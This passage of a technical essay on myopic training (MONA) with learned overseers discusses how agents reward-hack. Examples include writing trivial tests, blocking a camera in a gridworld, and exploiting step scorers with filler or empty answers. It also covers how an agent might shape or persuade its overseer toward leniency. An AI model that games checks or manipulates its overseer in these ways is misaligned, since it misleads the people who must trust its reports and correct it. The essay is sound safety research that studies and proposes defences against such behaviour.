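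That suggests she may rely on later behaviour that she would approve of if she saw it. This rule is hard to follow using only logs of success rates, because they don't show what the agent did to succeed. If "finished" means the program passed the agent's own tests, an agent that has learned to write trivial tests will appear to have become very good at finishing rewrites.

### Opposite lessons from the same episodes

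Suppose last month's logs of the programming task contain 1,000 episodes, and the agent wrote trivial tests in half and thorough tests in the other half. The logs record whether each program passed the agent's tests. Later, auditors examine the programs and record whether each solves the problem.

| What the record says about the program | After trivial tests | After thorough tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
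| It passed the agent's own tests | 95% | 60% |
| The audit found it correct | 30% | 70% |

An overseer who learns from the pass rates will value trivial tests at 0.95 and thorough tests at 0.60, and myopic training on her grades will teach the agent to write trivial tests. If she learns from the audits of the same episodes instead, she will value trivial tests at 0.30 and thorough tests at 0.70, and the agent will learn to write thorough ones. The only difference is the label she learns from. In both cases she grades each new step before the program exists, and her grades depend on how the agent wrote programs in the past.

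Designers may be tempted to use both labels. If audits get weight v and pass rates get the rest, thorough tests win when

0.70·v + 0.60·(1 − v) > 0.30·v + 0.95·(1 − v)

which requires v to be above 7/15, or about 47%. Adding a few audits to a large body of pass rates and fitting one score to the lot would leave the overseer favouring trivial tests. She would do better to ignore the pass rates.

### Audited labels

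The obvious restriction is to let the overseer learn only from results that somebody has checked independently. This stops a misleading measure from affecting the grades for earlier steps. A simple lesson doesn't need many audits. In the example, if auditors check 25 randomly chosen episodes of each kind, the chance that the sample would rank trivial tests above thorough ones is roughly one in a thousand. The episodes do have to be chosen at random, because auditors who look only at programs that failed their tests will hardly ever see programs that followed trivial tests.

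Audit mistakes that are equally likely after trivial and thorough tests narrow the gap between the two but rarely change which ranks higher. If auditors pass a share f of all broken programs, trivial tests appear to lead to correct programs with a frequency of 0.30 + 0.70·f, and thorough tests with a frequency of 0.70 + 0.30·f. The gap shrinks to 0.40·(1 − f), so thorough tests stay ahead unless the auditors pass every broken program. The ranking can reverse if the auditors are fooled only by programs that follow trivial tests, perhaps because those programs handle ordinary inputs and break on rare ones. Trivial tests then rank higher once the auditors pass more than 57% of the broken programs that follow them.

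Training can push the errors in that direction. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics, and an overseer who learns from audits similarly passes on the audits' blind spots. If some trivial tests lead to broken programs that auditors catch and others lead to broken programs that they miss, an overseer who learns fine-grained scores will come to prefer the second kind. A broad lesson, such as rating repetitive tests low in general, doesn't separate the two kinds, so the agent has less to exploit. Designers could also keep some deeper audits out of the overseer's training and use them only to check whether her judgement is still sound.

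### Episodes that the agent did not produce

Designers could instead let the overseer learn only from the work of other people or systems, so that its grades don't depend on the agent's growing skill at a hack. In the invented task with a preparatory step, suppose people who reach the prepared state finish the hack 2% of the time. The overseer will then value preparing at 0.8 + 1.2 × 0.02 = 0.824 and the normal route at 1, however good the agent becomes.

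The restriction does not correct a bad label, so the pass rates of honest but fallible programmers would still mislead the overseer. It also does not help if the other system learned from the same flawed reward, because that system's logs may contain the same hack. The overseer would also know nothing about steps that only the agent takes, and would never find out that the agent can now finish its rewrites.

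Stuart Armstrong, whose 2015 post inspired the box-pushing grid, proposed the *counterfactual oracle* to address a related problem. An oracle here is an AI system that only answers questions. If it predicts that a bank will fail, people who read the prediction may withdraw their money and cause the failure, and training would then reward the oracle for being right. In Armstrong's design, a random event occasionally erases the answer before anyone reads it. The oracle earns reward only on those occasions, according to how well the erased answer matched what happened. Its best policy is to predict what will happen if nobody sees its answer, so it gains nothing by making self-fulfilling predictions.

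An overseer could learn in a similar way from a small, randomly chosen share of episodes in which a person takes over right after the graded step and finishes the task. If she learned only from these episodes, her data would include the agent's unusual first steps, which a record of purely human work would lack, but none of its later behaviour. Her approval would therefore have no policy-level dependence.

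This would take a lot of human work. If people take over one episode in a hundred, 10,000 episodes yield 100 lessons, and somebody has to complete each of those 100 tasks. The trick that worked on the frozen model in the loan task could also still work. If the people who take over respond to a gloomy tone as that model did, summaries that signal the right decision through their tone will lead to more correct decisions, and the overseer will learn to favour them. The agent would benefit only after the overseer's next update, whereas in the published experiment it benefited at once.

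### Lessons that a person must understand and endorse

Under this restriction, results may suggest a lesson, but a person must understand why it holds and agree that it is a good reason to approve of a step before the overseer can use it. The restriction is meant to prevent the dangerous overseer Filan described, who can tell that an action leads to high reward but not that it does so by a trick. A reviewer who asked for the reason would reject a lesson based only on a correlation between tone and correct decisions.

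One commenter on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues proposed something similar for individual steps of reasoning. Human raters would compare two possible next steps while AI debaters pointed out problems, such as an irrelevant-looking step that might carry a hidden message. The raters would prefer several smaller steps they could follow to one leap they couldn't, even if the leap was correct. The commenter acknowledged that the scheme depends on people and debaters together being hard to fool, and thought this fairly safe to assume until AI systems become superhuman.

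However, it is easy to supply a plausible reason for a lesson. "Keep tests short so that failures are easy to read" is decent advice, and a reviewer might endorse it without noticing that short tests can also be easier for an agent to pass. If a language model drafts the lessons from the logs, it can produce a plausible reason for nearly any correlation. Reviewers would have to test the reason on new cases, for example by having auditors compare programs written after short tests with programs written after long tests for the same problems.

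The restriction also excludes good lessons. Experienced programmers can often tell that a set of tests covers too little before they can say why, and a rule that accepts only stated reasons would discard much of what they know. An example from Go suggests that careful study can recover some of these lessons. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, told Lindner that AI programs had shown some of the accepted wisdom about openings to be wrong. Some of the programs' opening moves looked bad to human players, who saw the point only after playing about ten moves further, in a game that typically lasts 200. A reviewer who judged those moves at a glance would have rejected the lesson, but might have accepted it after spending an afternoon on the variations. Go players could trust the results that led them to restudy the openings, though, because a program that appears to have won a game of Go has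 actually won it.

### Infrequent updates

Slowing the overseer's learning is the easiest restriction to apply. If she retrains once a quarter, the way she grades stays fixed for three months, so a hack that depends on her having learned to like its first step cannot start in that time.

The gap also makes changes easier to inspect. In the task with the preparatory step, an overseer who retrains when the agent finishes the hack 30% of the time will raise her grade for preparing from 0.86 to 1.16. A reviewer who had both versions grade the same list of steps would see that jump and could ask what caused it. With daily updates, the same rise might be spread over many changes, each too small to attract attention.

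On its own, though, retraining the overseer less often only delays the problem. The agent keeps practising the last move of the hack between updates, so the next update may change the grade even more sharply. Limiting the number of updates also doesn't reliably limit the length of the hacks the agent can learn. If the agent already makes the later moves for some other reason, a single update can teach the overseer the value of the whole sequence. Until it is updated, the overseer will also keep discouraging rewrites that the agent has learned to finish.

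### An evaluator that learns which ideas work

A reader of the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues proposed a more general form of MONA in which the evaluator learns. A weaker but trusted model makes the decisions, and a stronger, untrusted model advises it and earns reward only for advice that the weaker model likes. The weaker model is "allowed to learn over time which ideas work better". The reader considered this relatively safe because people would have reason to trust the weaker model, based on its architecture or something else about it.

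A commenter replied that the answer depended on whether people train the weaker model. If they train it to solve the task, it will learn always to accept the stronger model's advice and will no longer constrain anything. The commenter called this objection "pretty fatal". If they don't train it, they probably lose the main benefit of RL, which comes from generating actions that an evaluator then finds good. The commenter was less sure of this second objection. They added that the scheme would allow only the weaker model to act, whereas developers can apply MONA to their most capable model.

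The proposer answered that if the weaker model accepted everything, every suggestion would get the maximum reward and the stronger model would learn nothing. The stronger model's reward does not depend on whether the task succeeds. If it could earn approval with incomprehensible ideas, it would offer impressive-sounding nonsense, because nothing would push it towards incomprehensible ideas that work. On this account, the stronger model learns about the final reward only through the weaker model's predictions, which also reflect the weaker model's values.

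This answers the objection only if the weaker model stops discriminating between suggestions. A weaker model that learns accurately which suggestions lead to reward will discriminate very well, and its grades will carry the reward signal back to the stronger model. Another commenter said that the stronger model would end up suggesting exactly the actions that maximise reward, and the weaker model would carry them out. With only a little training, the weaker model would act partly on long-term reward and partly on its original values, and nobody could guarantee the mixture. This commenter thought the argument relied heavily on the assumption that the weaker model stays trustworthy.

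The proposer agreed with both points, at least for a weaker model that was extremely capable and cared only about reward, but still saw an advantage in training the evaluator less than the model that generates ideas. People would look at the resulting strategies and think "brilliant, I would never have thought of that", whereas they might not understand why an ordinary RL system's strategies worked at all. Pure MONA would be the special case in which the evaluator gets no RL, which the proposer expected to be enough for tasks where good ideas are easy to recognise. A learning evaluator might be necessary where good ideas are hard to recognise but still easier to recognise than to generate. Neither scheme would help where they are harder to recognise than to generate.

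One replier granted that an evaluator with little RL would be safer than one with a lot, but "not a lot safer", and asked for a better theoretical reason to trust it. The replier thought a small amount would be worth trying if MONA didn't work without training the evaluator, and added that if developers had another way to keep the evaluator human-like, they could perhaps apply it directly to the agent. The proposer thought that applying it to both models might reduce capability too much, and accepted that the idea was a kind of backup in case MONA fell short. Participants in the thread treat the amount of RL as the main thing to adjust, and assume that ideas "work" when they earn the task's reward. In the programming example, however, a little training on pass rates would move the evaluator towards trivial tests, while a lot of training on sound audits would move it away from them.

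## Experiments with step scorers trained on past outcomes

No published experiment directly tests the prediction that retraining the overseer on observed reward brings back ordinary RL. One experiment uses MONA's gridworld, but its overseer learns from examples labelled as hacks. Other experiments train overseers on results alone, but in tasks where the measured result is close to what the designers want.

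### A learned overseer in the camera gridworld

Camera Dropbox, the box-pushing environment from the MONA paper, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes. A camera ends the episode when a box enters the hole, unless the agent has blocked its view. The observed reward is 1 for each box. The designers' own score, which the agent never sees, is 1 for the first box and −1 for each further box. Each move carries a penalty of 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 moves. Blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes therefore gives an observed reward of 2 and a designers' score of 0, before move penalties.

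Farquhar and colleagues used *oracle* approval, which came from a policy that already behaves as intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, by the independent researcher Nathan Heath, replaces it with an overseer that has to learn.

Heath's overseer consists of two simple classifiers, trained on moves sampled from recorded trajectories. Given the time, the state and the action, one estimates the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of a hack. The approval is the difference:

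approval(t, s, a) = P(intended | t, s, a) − P(hack | t, s, a)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of runs in which the agent pushes a box in front of the camera end in a hack and 10% end in intended behaviour. The push then gets an approval of −0.5. This approval uses only information from past episodes, because the classifiers learn from earlier runs.

| Share of episodes | Ordinary RL | MONA, oracle approval | MONA, best learned approval |
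| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hack | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary RL and oracle approval come from result files that the DeepMind team released with its code. Those for learned approval come from Heath's own training run, which used a horizon of one move, 512 training samples for the classifiers and 1,536 training steps for the agent.

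The agent trained with learned approval neither hacked nor did the task in 88.1% of episodes, so its results are weak evidence that learned approval is as safe as oracle approval. An episode in which no box reaches the hole has a return of −0.5. If the 88.1% were all of that kind, the agent's average true return of −0.363 implies that its successful episodes averaged about 0.65. At that average, the agent took about 35 moves to push one box into a hole on a board of 16 cells, so it was probably wandering even when it succeeded.

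The agent had little chance to learn anything better. Heath's runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. If a training step is one move, 1,536 steps amount to about 30 full-length episodes. The hack takes a longer sequence of correct moves than the intended behaviour, so an agent that rarely manages the intended behaviour will hardly ever complete the hack. Heath makes the same point and asks whether the absence of hacking reflects MONA's protection or an approval signal too weak to train any coherent behaviour.

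The other runs don't show whether the zero result comes from myopic training or from too few training steps. Most configurations used a single random seed, and strong hacking did not return under any learned approval, including those with a horizon of four moves. Testing this requires an ordinary RL agent trained for the same 1,536 steps, because the 91.5% figure comes from an agent trained for far longer. If ordinary RL doesn't learn to hack in 1,536 steps either, the zero result is no evidence for myopic training.

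A longer run would still leave the main question open, because one of the two classifiers learned to penalise blocking the camera from runs labelled as hacks, and MONA is meant for an overseer who doesn't know what counts as a hack. An overseer trained on the observed reward of the same runs would come to favour blocking the camera once the agent regularly scored twice afterwards. Heath also doesn't describe retraining the classifiers as the agent changes, so the experiment does not test how the agent's new habits feed back into the approval.

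### Where Heath's account differs from the MONA paper

In the original experiment, blocking the camera works because it keeps the episode going after the first box. Heath instead describes an agent that places a ball in a designated box and blocks the camera to escape a monitoring penalty, but the original has no ball and no such penalty.

A difference in the objective matters more. Heath writes MONA's objective as a sum of approvals over the horizon, whereas Farquhar and colleagues add the approval to the immediate reward. Heath also calls the learned approval a "reward override". If the code does replace the observed reward, pushing in the second box no longer directly earns the agent any reward. In the theoretical argument, that immediate reward teaches a myopic agent to finish the hack, and without it the hack is much less likely to get started.

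Heath also attributes to the MONA paper a conjecture that safety falls monotonically as approval depends more on outcomes. The paper claims only a rough order, so a single pair of constructions in the wrong order would refute Heath's version but not the paper's.

### Step scores made from finished solutions

Most experience with learned step scores comes from mathematics. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model gives one score to the whole. *MATH-SHEPHERD*, which the MONA paper rules out, is a very pure example of scoring steps with information from past episodes. It labels each step by sampling eight completions and counting how many reach the correct answer.

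The method works at scale. Two models each wrote 15 solutions per problem, leaving about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems (the GSM8K dataset) and 270,000 to harder competition problems (the MATH dataset) after duplicates were removed. The step scorer then supplied rewards for training other models. This training raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small language model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With a scorer that graded only whole solutions, the model reached 81.8% and 31.3%.

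The labels carry less information about outcomes than they might. The scorer's training used the rule that a step is good if at least one of the eight completions succeeds. If a completion succeeds with probability p, the step gets a good label with probability

1 − (1 − p)⁸

which is 57% for p = 0.1 and already 94% for p = 0.3. A step that leads to the right answer 30% of the time therefore looks almost as good as one that leads there 90% of the time. The alternative rule, which records the share of successes, estimates the action value directly and would pass much more of the outcome back to earlier steps. That is an advantage when the outcome is right and a danger when it is hackable.

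*MATH-SHEPHERD* trained the agent with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method that normally lets later rewards count towards earlier steps. It changed only the timing of the rewards, so the training was not myopic. The scorer also stayed fixed. The improvement therefore shows that scores learned from outcomes can train a model, but the experiment did not test what happens to a myopic agent when its overseer keeps learning.

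Later work has partly moved away from counting completions. A survey passage in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites a finding that language model judges produce better training data for step scorers. A judge can object to a step for wrong reasoning even if most completions recover from it.

### A scorer retrained on the agent's own results

AgentPRM is the published method closest to the theoretical case. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) tests it on ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent types commands to complete a household task, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, in at most 30 actions.

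AgentPRM repeats three stages. The current agent first plays 10,000 episodes. For each state and action in the logs, the method then averages the discounted reward that followed in every episode that passed through them, and trains a scorer Q on those averages. Finally, the agent trains to maximise

E[Q(s, a)] − β · KL(new policy, previous policy)

where the KL term measures how far the agent has moved from its previous version and β sets the penalty for moving. Then the cycle starts again with the new agent.

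The formula credits each turn with only its own score and leaves out scores from later turns, so the optimisation is myopic at the level of turns, although Choudhury presents the method as a form of actor-critic learning. All the foresight comes from the scorer, which is retrained on the outcomes of the agent's own recent episodes.

The agent, a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, started with a success rate of 64.9% on 134 games of a kind it had not trained on. After successive rounds it reached 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1%, though the last gain was only three games and could be chance. Within each round, success rose and then levelled off, and retraining the scorer let it rise again, as the comparison with policy iteration predicts.

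That supports half of the theoretical prediction, namely that myopic training on retrained scores can raise the reward for whole episodes, round after round, even though no reward passes backwards in the agent's own updates. ALFWorld provides little evidence about the other half, which concerns hacks, because its reward is success at the task, and that is also what the designers want.

Choudhury also tried a scorer that learns without outcome rewards, by learning to distinguish an expert's moves from the agent's. It brought the agent close to the expert's level in a single round. In ALFWorld, at least, an overseer could be useful without knowing which episodes had succeeded, if someone could supply expert play.

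### Exploiting the scorer

AgentPRM ran into a problem that Choudhury calls reward hacking. With a scorer trained on 10,000 episodes, the agent's success rate began to fall after 400 training steps, dropping from 82% to 70%, while its scores kept rising. The agent had found actions that the scorer overrated. Choudhury trained several scorers on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree about such actions, but their scores all rose together.

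This failure differs from the one MONA addresses. Approval rises while the *observed* reward falls, and the next round of retraining helps because the new logs contain the failures that the overrated actions led to. In a multi-step hack like the one in Camera Dropbox, the observed reward rises while the designers' score falls. Retraining then makes the problem worse, because the hack earns a high observed reward in the new logs. An experimenter who records only approval and observed reward can detect an exploited scorer but will mistake a successful hack for progress.

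Models trained on mathematics often exploit their scorers. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a scorer on human labels for individual steps and used it to train three language models. When they credited each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores, training collapsed at the beginning. The models learned to write opening remarks about how to approach the problem, which scored well, without ever solving it.

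Their remedy credits each step with the lowest score from that step on, and gives nothing to steps after the worst one. Invented scores for a four-step solution show the difference:

| Step | Score | Sum of scores from here on | Credit by lowest score | Myopic credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says how to begin | 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| Restates the plan | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Makes an error | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
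| Gives an answer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

When step scores are summed, a model can raise its total by adding more remarks that score well, but it gains nothing from them when only the lowest score counts. Cheng and colleagues found that switching from the sum to the lowest score let the scorer train models about as well as checking final answers did, in 30% of the training steps. Their best result, an average accuracy of 53.3% over five benchmarks, came from adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems.

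Neither rule is myopic, since an error at step three changes the credit for step one in both. Myopic credit probably wouldn't have stopped this exploit either. At step three, another remark would score about 0.8 and an attempted calculation would risk −0.5, so the agent would keep making remarks. It would be repeating a single-step hack, which requires no planning for later steps.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes another equally simple exploit, in which models learn to give empty or nonsensical answers because the scorer rates them highly. A short horizon does not prevent this when the whole answer is one empty step. The paper traces the problem partly to the labels used to train the scorer. When a scorer was trained on the same data set with labels from an unsupervised scorer instead, models did not learn to give these trivial answers.

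*ScalePRM* (2025), whose scorer also learned without known correct answers, reports that the model learned to append a different, already solved problem after failing at the one it was given. The scorer then gave the whole response full marks. With two versions of the scorer, this exploit produced a perfect training reward within 50 to 100 training steps. Averaging step scores with a score for the whole answer led to another exploit, in which the model split its work into more and more steps. These rewards depended on the whole response, so this training was not myopic either.

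Outcome checks can also be wrong. Cheng and colleagues saw training collapse within five updates after an automatic checker marked some long, highly repetitive answers as correct. An overseer retrained on that checker's labels would have learned to approve repetitive answers.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments combines the three conditions the theory concerns: myopic optimisation, an overseer repeatedly retrained on observed reward, and a hack the overseer cannot recognise as one.

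| Experiment | Myopic? | What the scorer learned from | Retrained on the agent's new results? | Could the observed reward favour an undesired multi-step strategy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heath's best run | Yes | Runs labelled as intended or hacked | None described | Yes |
| *MATH-SHEPHERD* | No | Correct final answers | No | Hardly |
| AgentPRM | Yes, by turn | Success at the task | Yes, three rounds | Hardly |
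| *Stop Summation* | No | Human labels for steps | No | Hardly |

Camera Dropbox would be a good environment for combining them, since training takes little compute and the code is public. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative.

The agent would keep the observed reward as its immediate reward and train with a horizon of one move. The overseer would be a model that takes a state and an action and predicts the total observed reward for the rest of the episode. It would learn only from finished episodes, grade each new move before the agent makes the next one, and retrain after every batch. It would never receive the designers' score or labels marking hacks.

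The overseer must be able to see the box in front of the camera, because otherwise the experiment would test an overseer that can't observe the scene properly. The only thing it should not know is that the designers object to the box being there.

At least four comparisons would be necessary, all with the same training budget:

- ordinary RL, to show that the budget is large enough for the hack to appear
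- myopic training with oracle approval
- myopic training with an overseer trained once on early episodes and then frozen
- myopic training with an overseer retrained on the designers' score for the same episodes

If hacking appears when the overseer is retrained on observed reward but not when it is frozen, retraining causes the hacking. If hacking also does not appear when the overseer is retrained on the designers' score, the cause is, more specifically, the use of observed reward as the training label.

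The theory also predicts roughly *when* hacking should start. Suppose the intended behaviour takes 10 moves and earns 0.90, while the full hack takes 25 moves and earns 1.75. An agent that blocks the camera, pushes in one box and then fails to push in the other uses up all 50 moves and earns 0.50. If it completes the hack with probability h after blocking the camera, blocking is worth

1.75·h + 0.50·(1 − h) = 0.50 + 1.25·h

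and overtakes the intended behaviour at h = 0.32. The experimenter can measure h and the overseer's grade for blocking after each round. If the grade overtakes the alternative well before or well after that point, something other than accurate learning from outcomes is driving the result, such as errors in the overseer's model.

Three rounds of retraining, as in AgentPRM, may be far too few for a hack to appear. If each round adds only one move of foresight, a hack that takes 25 moves could need more than 20 rounds. Farquhar and colleagues already have a variant with four translucent boxes, in which the agent must use one, two or three of them to block the camera. Versions that require more boxes should need more rounds before the hack appears.

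An easier test could come first, repeating one of Farquhar and colleagues' PPO experiments with a different approval function. The original experiment started from an agent that always hacked and trained it with MONA and oracle approval. The agent unlearned the hack in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch, which ruled out the explanation that MONA agents behave well only because they never come across the hack. In the new test, approval would come from an overseer trained on the hacking agent's own observed rewards, and little else would need to change. The theory predicts that the agent would go on hacking, provided the overseer also has enough examples of intended behaviour to correctly value it at about half as much as the hack.

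Every run should record the approval, the observed reward and the designers' score. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tracks a similar pair, the scorer's reward and true accuracy, while it trains a small language model on competition problems. The designers' score is also needed here because the observed reward may itself be unreliable. About ten seeds per condition, as in the original PPO experiments, would be enough to tell a reliable difference from a lucky run.

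The programming task would be a useful second setting, with a language model as the overseer, learning from the pass rate on the agent's own tests. The task has only two steps, so a single round of retraining could matter. But a language model may already judge ten identical tests to be odd. The experiment would then measure how long it keeps that judgment while training on logs in which such tests come with excellent scores.

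## Whether an agent gains a reason to shape what the overseer learns

An overseer who retrains on the agent's episodes learns from whatever the agent does. If it writes trivial tests for a month, those are what she studies. An agent might therefore choose some actions to influence what she learns, such as using a style of test whose success will make her more lenient. With some exceptions, training that credits each action only with its own grade doesn't reward this. But she can also learn wrong lessons that favour the agent when it isn't trying to influence her.

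### The path through the next update

Suppose training runs in rounds. In round k, the agent plays a batch of episodes, the overseer snapshot φ_k grades every step, and training updates the agent. The overseer then learns from the results and becomes φ_(k+1), who grades the next round. An action in round k can therefore affect later grades along the path

action → result of its episode → φ_(k+1) → grades in round k+1

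This path is the source of policy-level dependence, but training sends no credit back along it. The update for taking action a in state s in round k is

α · [r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a; φ_k)] · ∇ log π(a | s)

and φ_(k+1) does not appear in it. When the new overseer gives a higher grade, that grade reinforces the later action that received it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an action lowers today's grade by 0.05 and makes the next overseer add 0.10 to each of 10,000 later grades. The action raises total approval by about 1,000 points, but training credits it with only −0.05 and makes it less likely. If the new overseer adds 0.10 whatever the agent does, the bonus cancels out on average, as the tampering button's 10 points did under decoupled approval. If she adds it only to certain kinds of step, training reinforces those steps, but still not the earlier action that taught her to favor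 them.

Abram Demski's essay *Partial Agency* mentions "stop-gradients" as another name for this kind of myopia. In machine learning, a stop-gradient makes the algorithm treat a quantity as constant, even though the quantity depends on the parameters it is adjusting. In myopic approval training, the algorithm treats the overseer this way.

Ordinary RL also ignores an action's effects on later episodes, because the return it credits to the action only counts rewards up to the end of the current episode. So when the overseer learns only between episodes, crediting each episode separately is what keeps the agent from gaining a reason to shape what the overseer learns, and MONA adds no further protection.

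### When the overseer learns during the episode

If the overseer updates mid-episode, ordinary RL will credit an early step with the more generous grades that follow. Strictly myopic training does not do this unless the updated overseer grades the same action that changed her. In that case, the action affects its own approval through the update, and Theorem 3.1 no longer rules out an incentive to cause that update.

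A longer optimisation horizon gives the agent more opportunities to benefit from shaping what the overseer learns. In the longer-horizon variants of MONA that Farquhar and colleagues describe, an overseer update that arrives within the horizon can increase the agent's reward, so designers should keep the overseer fixed for longer than the horizon. A discount factor sets no sharp limit, since with γ = 0.9 a more generous grade 20 steps later still counts at 12% of its value.

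Human overseers are harder to keep fixed, because a person can change her mind while reading the work she is about to grade. Suppose the agent submits ten short tests with an argument that short tests are best. If the argument persuades her, the agent earns a higher grade for this step, and she may stay persuaded for months. Training rewards the immediate persuasion, and the lasting change in her standards is a side effect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues more broadly that common alignment practices, including standard reward modelling, treat people's preferences as fixed and so may reward AI systems for influencing them.

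### A myopic learner that cooperates with its future self

A learner can also look myopic by design and still sacrifice present reward for later reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built small tests to detect this. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in a learner's data that its own behaviour causes, as when a news recommender changes what its readers like.

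An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner actually does it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. Whenever the overseer learns from the agent, an incentive to teach her leniency is present, and crediting each step separately is supposed to hide it.

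Their main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperated last time | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last time | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always gains the agent 0.5 immediately and loses it 1 at the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. A myopic agent should defect, which is what the designers want in this test. Cooperating corresponds to accepting a lower grade now to make the overseer more generous later.

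A policy-gradient learner with γ = 0 passed the test by learning to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still updated myopically on the same rewards, and selection used only the reward from the last step of the interval. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate.

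Selection favors cooperators because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its latest reward is usually 0, while a habitual defector's is usually −0.5. An appendix illustrates this with five cooperating agents and selection after every step. One agent switches to defecting, earns 0.5 and is copied over another agent. The copy also earns 0.5 at first, because the agent it replaced had just cooperated, while the original defector drops to −0.5. If the example continues with the same payoffs, both defectors soon earn −0.5 while the cooperators earn 0, and copies of cooperators replace the defectors within a few steps.

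Krueger and colleagues expected large populations to matter because they are more likely to contain an unusual learner that does well in the long run. Such a learner can spread quickly. If one learner in 1,000 has a habit that keeps it and its copies in the top fifth, their number doubles at each selection. After eight selections, they make up more than a fifth of the population.

Selection over a longer period has a similar effect. When an outer policy-gradient learner replaced population-based training and was rewarded for the total over the last T steps, cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1.

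### Averages that mix different overseers

Q-learning failed the test without any selection between learners. It estimates the value of each action from experience and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Krueger and colleagues set its discount factor to zero, so each estimate was the action's average immediate reward. It still cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, and the cooperation persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps.

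If each move followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average a reward of 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that rarely changes its move mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for −0.5. Its averages then make cooperation look about as good as defection. The failure needed an unusual start, in which the agent had one artificial memory of defecting after a defection and the first round counted the previous move as cooperation. Without that start, the agent always learned to defect.

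The same confusion could arise with a learning overseer, though nobody appears to have tested it. Suppose the agent estimates the value of short tests from a year of grades without recording which overseer snapshot gave each one. It wrote short tests mostly after the overseer had learned to be generous, and long ones mostly when she was strict. Short tests will then have a higher average grade even if every snapshot graded the two kinds equally. The agent gets credit for generosity that its own earlier behaviour may have produced. Comparing only grades from the same snapshot avoids this.

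### Selection among runs

Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best. Suppose two runs each have their own overseer, who learns only from that run. In one run, the agent happens to end each episode with a reassuring summary, which has made its overseer lenient, and the average grade is 0.85. The other overseer gives an average of 0.70 for work that auditors consider equally good. A developer who keeps the run with the higher approval selects the agent that made its overseer lenient, although no update within that run rewarded the agent for doing so. Restarting from the checkpoint with the highest recent approval has the same effect.

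If all the runs share one overseer, general leniency raises all their grades equally and doesn't change the ranking. A run can still gain an advantage if the overseer becomes lenient only towards habits particular to that run. Ranking the runs by audits that aren't used to train the overseer would remove that advantage, as long as the audits are sound.

Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping* as a remedy. Learners rotate through copies of the environment, so the benefit of one learner's cooperation goes to the next learner to arrive. Cooperating therefore raises a competitor's score, which makes it a disadvantage in selection. In most versions of the test, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection, but with ten learners and selection after every step, cooperation still reached as much as 20%. Context swapping also stopped the Q-learning failures.

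In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, recommending an article increased a user's interest in similar articles, and users came back more or less often depending on how much they liked the top recommendation. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more of this shift than training without it only when accuracy exceeded 60%, which suggests that weaker recommenders couldn't exploit the incentive. Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the shift. Krueger and colleagues considered it unsuitable for this setting because the copies of the service came to differ, so the best recommendations in one were no longer the best in another.

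Overseers who learn from different runs would also come to judge steps differently. Rotating them between runs would probably work best early on, while they still agree about most steps.

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) have since applied population-based training to language models in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They train eight models in parallel and replace a model that falls far enough behind with a copy of a stronger one. Their method outperformed eight independent runs with the same computing budget on two sets of reasoning problems and two sets of multi-turn tool-use tasks. They select models by their results on held-out tasks with automatic checks, so a model can't gain from having taught an overseer to be lenient, as it could if developers selected on a learning overseer's approval. No published experiment appears to have repeated Krueger and colleagues'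 tests with language models and a learning overseer.

### Goals that the training did not supply

An agent may also already have goals that extend beyond the episode. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a "character" that developers have instilled in the model. A model that cared about what future overseers would approve could accept a lower grade now to influence them.

Myopic training discourages this if influencing the overseer lowers the action's grade. An action that loses 0.05 becomes less likely, whatever the agent hopes to gain from it later. But the agent may have two ways to write its tests that earn the same grade, one of which produces results that will mislead the overseer when she retrains. Training favours neither, so the agent can choose between them based on its existing goals. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a myopic agent has no reason to learn opaque strategies,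 partly because carrying them out probably has extra disadvantages. That offers little protection when the misleading option is as easy as the honest one. Their experiments did not include an agent with goals of this kind.

### Drift without an aim

Removing an agent's incentive to shape what the overseer learns does not prevent it from doing so. Krueger and colleagues note that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences may still change them incidentally, and that it has no incentive to preserve them either. An agent can therefore mislead an overseer by accident, making her too generous, and she can then reinforce the behaviour that misled her.

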